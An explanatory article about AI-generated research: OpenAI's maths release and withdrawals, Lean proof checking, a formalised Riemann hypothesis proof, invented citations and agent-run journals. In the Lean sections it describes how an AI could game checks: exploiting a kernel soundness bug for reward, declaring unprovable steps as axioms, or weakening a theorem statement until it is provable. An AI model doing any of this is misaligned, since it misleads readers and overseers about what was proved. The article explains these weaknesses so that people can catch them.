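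## AI-run research: proof checkers, withdrawn papers and journals for machines

AI systems now write research papers as well as check them, and can write them much faster than people can read them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts.

### How OpenAI produced the manuscripts

An unreleased OpenAI model wrote the papers, which report solving or making progress on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI put the papers in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and its history, along with rules for revising and citing them.

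About 45 percent of the papers in OpenAI's maths release came with code for Lean, a proof checker, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. OpenAI warned about the rest that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to some of the papers. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

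The warning was sensible, because the model made progress on only about 9 percent of the problems, and when most attempts fail, even good screening lets some failures through. If the model had written a plausible argument for every problem and OpenAI's screening had let through one wrong argument in 100, about 36 of the 372 published results would be wrong. The real number is probably lower, since the model may have reported failure on many problems and Lean has confirmed many of the successes.

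### A sign error and three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one paper had a sign error, such as a plus where there should be a minus. The error invalidated an argument in that paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

None of the three came with Lean code, so no program had checked every step. Other checkers can also easily miss a sign error. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of AI reviewers, the best system found fewer than half of the small changes to mathematics, such as flipped signs.

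It is unclear who found the error, or how. A mathematician outside OpenAI may have noticed it while reading the paper, which would be evidence that outside readers can correct a release of this size quickly. Or OpenAI may have found it while trying to translate the proof into Lean, which would show only that the company was still checking its papers after publishing them.

OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper. It also revised 14 others, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some revisions repaired proofs, and others corrected a theorem's statement or clarified its assumptions. A spokesperson said the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws a paper if it can't be repaired.

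A journal typically takes more than two years to retract a paper. OpenAI could act in a day partly because it had no outside authors to consult and no university inquiry to wait for. The three withdrawals were less than 1 percent of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, but this low rate counts only errors found in the first day.

Finding the rest could take one referee about 16 years, if each of those 400 papers took two weeks to read. 金融界 also reports that a group of professional mathematicians criticised OpenAI for publishing so many papers at once. The group said that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work, called the release a display of power, and urged colleagues to stop working with the company. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, reposted the statement.

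### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could do this by hand, but there are too many steps, so people use a computer. In 2003, referees who had spent years on Thomas Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales then led a team that produced a formal proof.

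Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Lean is the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians, and that its main attraction is Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already verified.

To use Lean, an author writes the theorem in Lean's language, then supplies a proof. The proof can leave small gaps for Lean's search programs to fill. Lean expands the result into a long series of tiny steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. If a minus sign should have been a plus, a later step will not follow and the kernel will reject the proof.

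Readers have to trust the kernel, but not the model that wrote the proof or the programs that filled its gaps. The kernel rejects invalid steps, however unreliable the model is. It is also independent of the model. It was not trained on the same text, so there is no reason to expect it to accept the same mistakes.

The reader has much less to check than the whole proof. They have to check that the formal statement, including every definition it uses, means what the paper claims. They also have to check the axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. A model that can't prove a step could declare it an axiom, and Lean would then accept everything that follows from it. This is easy to catch, because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and most of Mathlib uses the same three.

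The kernel itself can have mistakes. Xena links to a post-mortem, dated 1 August 2026, on a "soundness bug" in Lean's kernel, a fault that could let it accept a proof of something false. Such a bug is a bigger worry with AI-written proofs. A person is unlikely to exploit one by accident, but a developer may train a model by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts its work, and exploiting a bug would earn the same reward as a real proof. Programmers have written separate kernels for Lean in other languages, and checking a proof with two or three of them makes it much less likely that a single bug will let a false theorem through.

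### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone asks a model to prove that there are infinitely many of them. A good formal statement would be that for every number n there is a number p such that

p > n **and** p is prime **and** p + 2 is prime.

Now suppose the model writes instead that for every n there is a p such that

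**if** p > n, **then** p is prime and p + 2 is prime.

The two statements look similar, but the second is trivial. Setting p = 0 proves it, because zero is never greater than n and a statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Lean would rightly accept this one-line proof, but it proves nothing about twin primes.

Definitions can hide the same kind of fault. In Lean, if 3 and 5 are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), then 3 − 5 equals 0, because no natural number is negative. By this rule, the age of the Ostley Bridge in 1850 would be 0 years, not −39. A reader who doesn't know this rule may think a theorem about differences covers cases that it doesn't.

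Code can also prove an interesting theorem other than the one in the paper's title. Buzzard reports that 290 of OpenAI's theorems come with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem (blog post quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a result Buzzard still considers impressive.

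Buzzard points out that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and thinks the company published before some of the code was finished. So this was not deception, but readers who saw only that a paper had Lean code could easily have been misled. For about 250 theorems, the code does at least state the main result. According to Xena, nobody has yet systematically run the other tests that AI-written code needs on many of these.

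Some people want to go further and translate all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports the goal but warns that a poorly run effort would probably do lasting damage. A faulty definition seems one likely cause. If a model added a wrong definition to a shared library, thousands of later proofs might use it, and the kernel would accept them all. Replacing the definition would mean repairing every proof that depended on it.

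### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A referee who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it.

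The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and gives another. Mathlib states the hypothesis in a few lines, which say roughly that if the zeta function equals zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. A reader can compare these lines with a textbook, look up the definition of the zeta function, and leave the kernel to check a proof.

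Such a reader has to understand details like the exclusion of s = 1. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires a function to have a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns one. Excluding s = 1 keeps the assigned value from affecting the hypothesis.

The statement was also written before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the theory of these functions to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll had no proof to fit the statement to. An author who writes both, as the model did in the twin primes example, may unknowingly weaken the statement until it can be proved.

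*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct on 21 November, after several independent checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes computer checks that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also ran. These checks confirmed both the original result and a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes close relatives of the zeta function. They also confirmed a 76,000-line version of the proof that appeared on 25 November, which our referee could read in less than three days.

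Lean's community settled the matter in a day, whereas Hales's referees took years to become almost certain. Disagreements are also easier to resolve, because someone who doubted the result would have to point to a fault in the statement, a definition, an axiom or the kernel, and others could then look at the same few lines. But a certificate doesn't explain why a theorem is true, and it covers only the formal proof. An article that describes the proof in English can still contain mistakes.

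Taylor says that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now use one to verify their own papers in Lean. Mathematics journals might therefore soon be able to ask for formal proofs without excluding most authors. Formal proofs would not help with the study of rust in the Ostley Bridge, because Lean could confirm that the average follows from the readings in the spreadsheet but could not detect that the gauge showed 14 and not 4.

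### References to papers that don't exist

Outside mathematics, the closest thing to a proof checker is a large database of papers. Such databases list most papers that exist, so they can help check whether a cited one is real. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used this approach to estimate how many references language models have invented. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Presumably humans wrote nearly all of these papers, some with help from AI.

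Their program looked up each title in two databases and matched 95.1 percent of the references. It then used a language model to set aside non-academic references and clean up titles it had misread. Finally, it searched for the remaining titles on Google Scholar. Many of the references that still had no match were real works that the databases had missed or the program had misread.

In İlter's audit of survey papers, mistakes like these had produced hundreds of false accusations. The share of references without a match had been fairly steady until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Zhao and colleagues account for these mistakes by treating that earlier share as the normal error rate and attributing only the increase since then to language models.

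If 10 references in 1,000 had no match in 2021 and 14 had none in 2025, the estimate would be four invented references per 1,000. The method can measure the problem reliably, but it can't identify which four of the 14 are invented, so it doesn't produce a list of references to correct. An editor who treated all 14 as invented would be wrong about ten.

| Collection | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
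|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (working papers, mainly in social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total was in PubMed Central, where the papers had already been peer reviewed.

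The subtraction assumes that nothing else changed after 2022. If authors had also started to cite more works that databases don't list, the method would count those as inventions. Language models are still the most likely cause, because papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references. The estimate may well be too low, since the method checks only titles. It misses invented references that use a real title and real papers cited for something they don't contain. On Wikipedia, Wiki Education found real sources cited for something they don't contain far more often than invented sources.

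Most of the invented references got past moderation and peer review. Manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators had 4.5 times the rate of invented references, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of all those submitted to arXiv still appeared there. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained. If the same references had to pass both kinds of check, about two-thirds would get through. Moderators and referees aren't asked to look up every reference, so these figures show how rarely anyone does so rather than how difficult it is.

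Google Scholar's catalogue is also becoming less reliable. It creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and a growing number of these entries match no real publication. An author who looks up an invented paper may therefore find it listed. The same kind of circular sourcing kept a false inventor of the toaster on Wikipedia. It could even affect Zhao and colleagues' program, which accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it, and so would accept an invented reference once enough authors had copied it.

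### Whether models can judge research proposals

No catalogue can show whether a project is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, models chose the proposal they thought experts had labelled better. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people.

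Even 60 percent may overstate the model's ability. It amounts to about 55 of 92 pairs, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 25. A lucky score is even more likely when it is the best of several models' scores. Sarah Wang (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that, of three newer models in November, two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

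The test covers only one field. If people match the labels only 77 percent of the time, the experts' choice must be debatable for many pairs, and an expert's preference doesn't prove that a project would have succeeded. Still, the test suggests that the method OpenAI used in mathematics won't transfer easily. A company can give a model 4,000 problems and keep the proofs that pass Lean, but if it asked for 4,000 research proposals and kept those that another model preferred, its selection might be little better than random.

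### A journal for AI agents

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, November 2026) argued that research by AI agents needs its own institutions. Human journals rely on papers taking a long time to write, on researchers caring about their reputations, and on referees having partly independent views. An AI agent can write a paper quickly, can be copied or replaced by its owner, and may make the same errors as the agents that review its work.

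Törnberg proposes seven principles:

- those who benefit from shared work must contribute to it
- editors and reviewers must be accountable, and authors able to appeal
- conflicting functions should be separate
- reviewers should be independent
- criticism must lead to correction
- people should set the goals
- institutions should test and revise their own rules.

MoltJournal, a not-for-profit journal for AI agents that Törnberg designed and runs, applies the first five.

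Operators of AI agents share the work of reviewing. An operator earns credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and spends them to submit papers. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator has to supply three for every paper submitted, so the number of reviews keeps up with the number of papers. The credits belong to the operator, not the agent, because an agent with a bad record could return under another name.

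Human conferences such as ICML already require some authors to review, but this doesn't ensure that they review well. The problem is worse for agents, because they can produce a superficial review with almost no effort. Törnberg acknowledges this, and also warns that operators might collude by approving each other's papers, or that credits might keep newcomers out.

Törnberg's answer is to have others review the reviews. But if similar models do that too, they may overlook the same errors and approve the flawed reviews. The journal could test reviewers more reliably by adding a known mistake to some manuscripts before sending them out, and giving credits only to reviewers who find it.

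To keep reviewers independent, Törnberg would choose them from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Each reviewer would record a verdict before seeing the others', and the journal would record which model wrote each review so that researchers could later look for shared errors. Both steps seem more useful than mixing model families, which barely helped in Gorbett and colleagues' tests. Zubeldia and colleagues' results suggest that a journal would gain more by having one reviewer run the code and another read the cited papers.

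The journal also judges a paper's soundness separately from its importance. It can then publish replications and negative results, which human journals often reject, and use importance only to decide what to show readers first. This separation fits the evidence that AI reviewers can find many errors in a paper but did badly at choosing between proposals on *TASTE*.

The most promising proposal is Törnberg's, which would treat publication as a provisional judgement and record separately that a journal published a claim and how well supported the claim is now. The entry for the Ostley Bridge study would still show when it appeared, but also that its conclusion was in doubt because of a gauge reading. The record would link each correction to later papers that depend on the claim.

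OpenAI's withdrawals show how useful those links can be. The company knew that two other papers used the faulty construction, so it withdrew all three on the same day. Nobody had a list of the papers that relied on the omega-3 trial, and researchers went on citing it long after its retraction. Agents could keep such links up to date more easily than people, since they could record what each argument relies on as they write it. They would sometimes get this wrong, though, and a missing link would leave a false claim looking sound.

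### What there is to go on so far

AI agents have worked as both authors and reviewers at Agents4Science, a conference, and on aiXiv, a platform for sharing AI-written research. Törnberg takes these projects as evidence that agents can fill both roles, but not that the usual rules suit them. Even if agents can fill these roles, the papers they produce may be wrong.

Törnberg presents MoltJournal as an illustration and reports no results from it, so it is too early to say whether its credits improve reviews or only increase their number. Törnberg designed and operates the journal, and declares an interest in its success. To test the principles behind it, Törnberg proposes experiments in which researchers would give identical groups of agents the same tasks under different rules. They would then compare how many known errors each group found and whether it kept to the goals people had set.

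Such experiments are hard to run on human institutions. NeurIPS's trials with two committees, for example, needed many extra reviews from busy people. With agents, researchers could repeat a trial dozens of times, changing one rule at a time. They would have to rerun the trials as models change, because a rule that produces careful reviews from this year's models may not work on their replacements.
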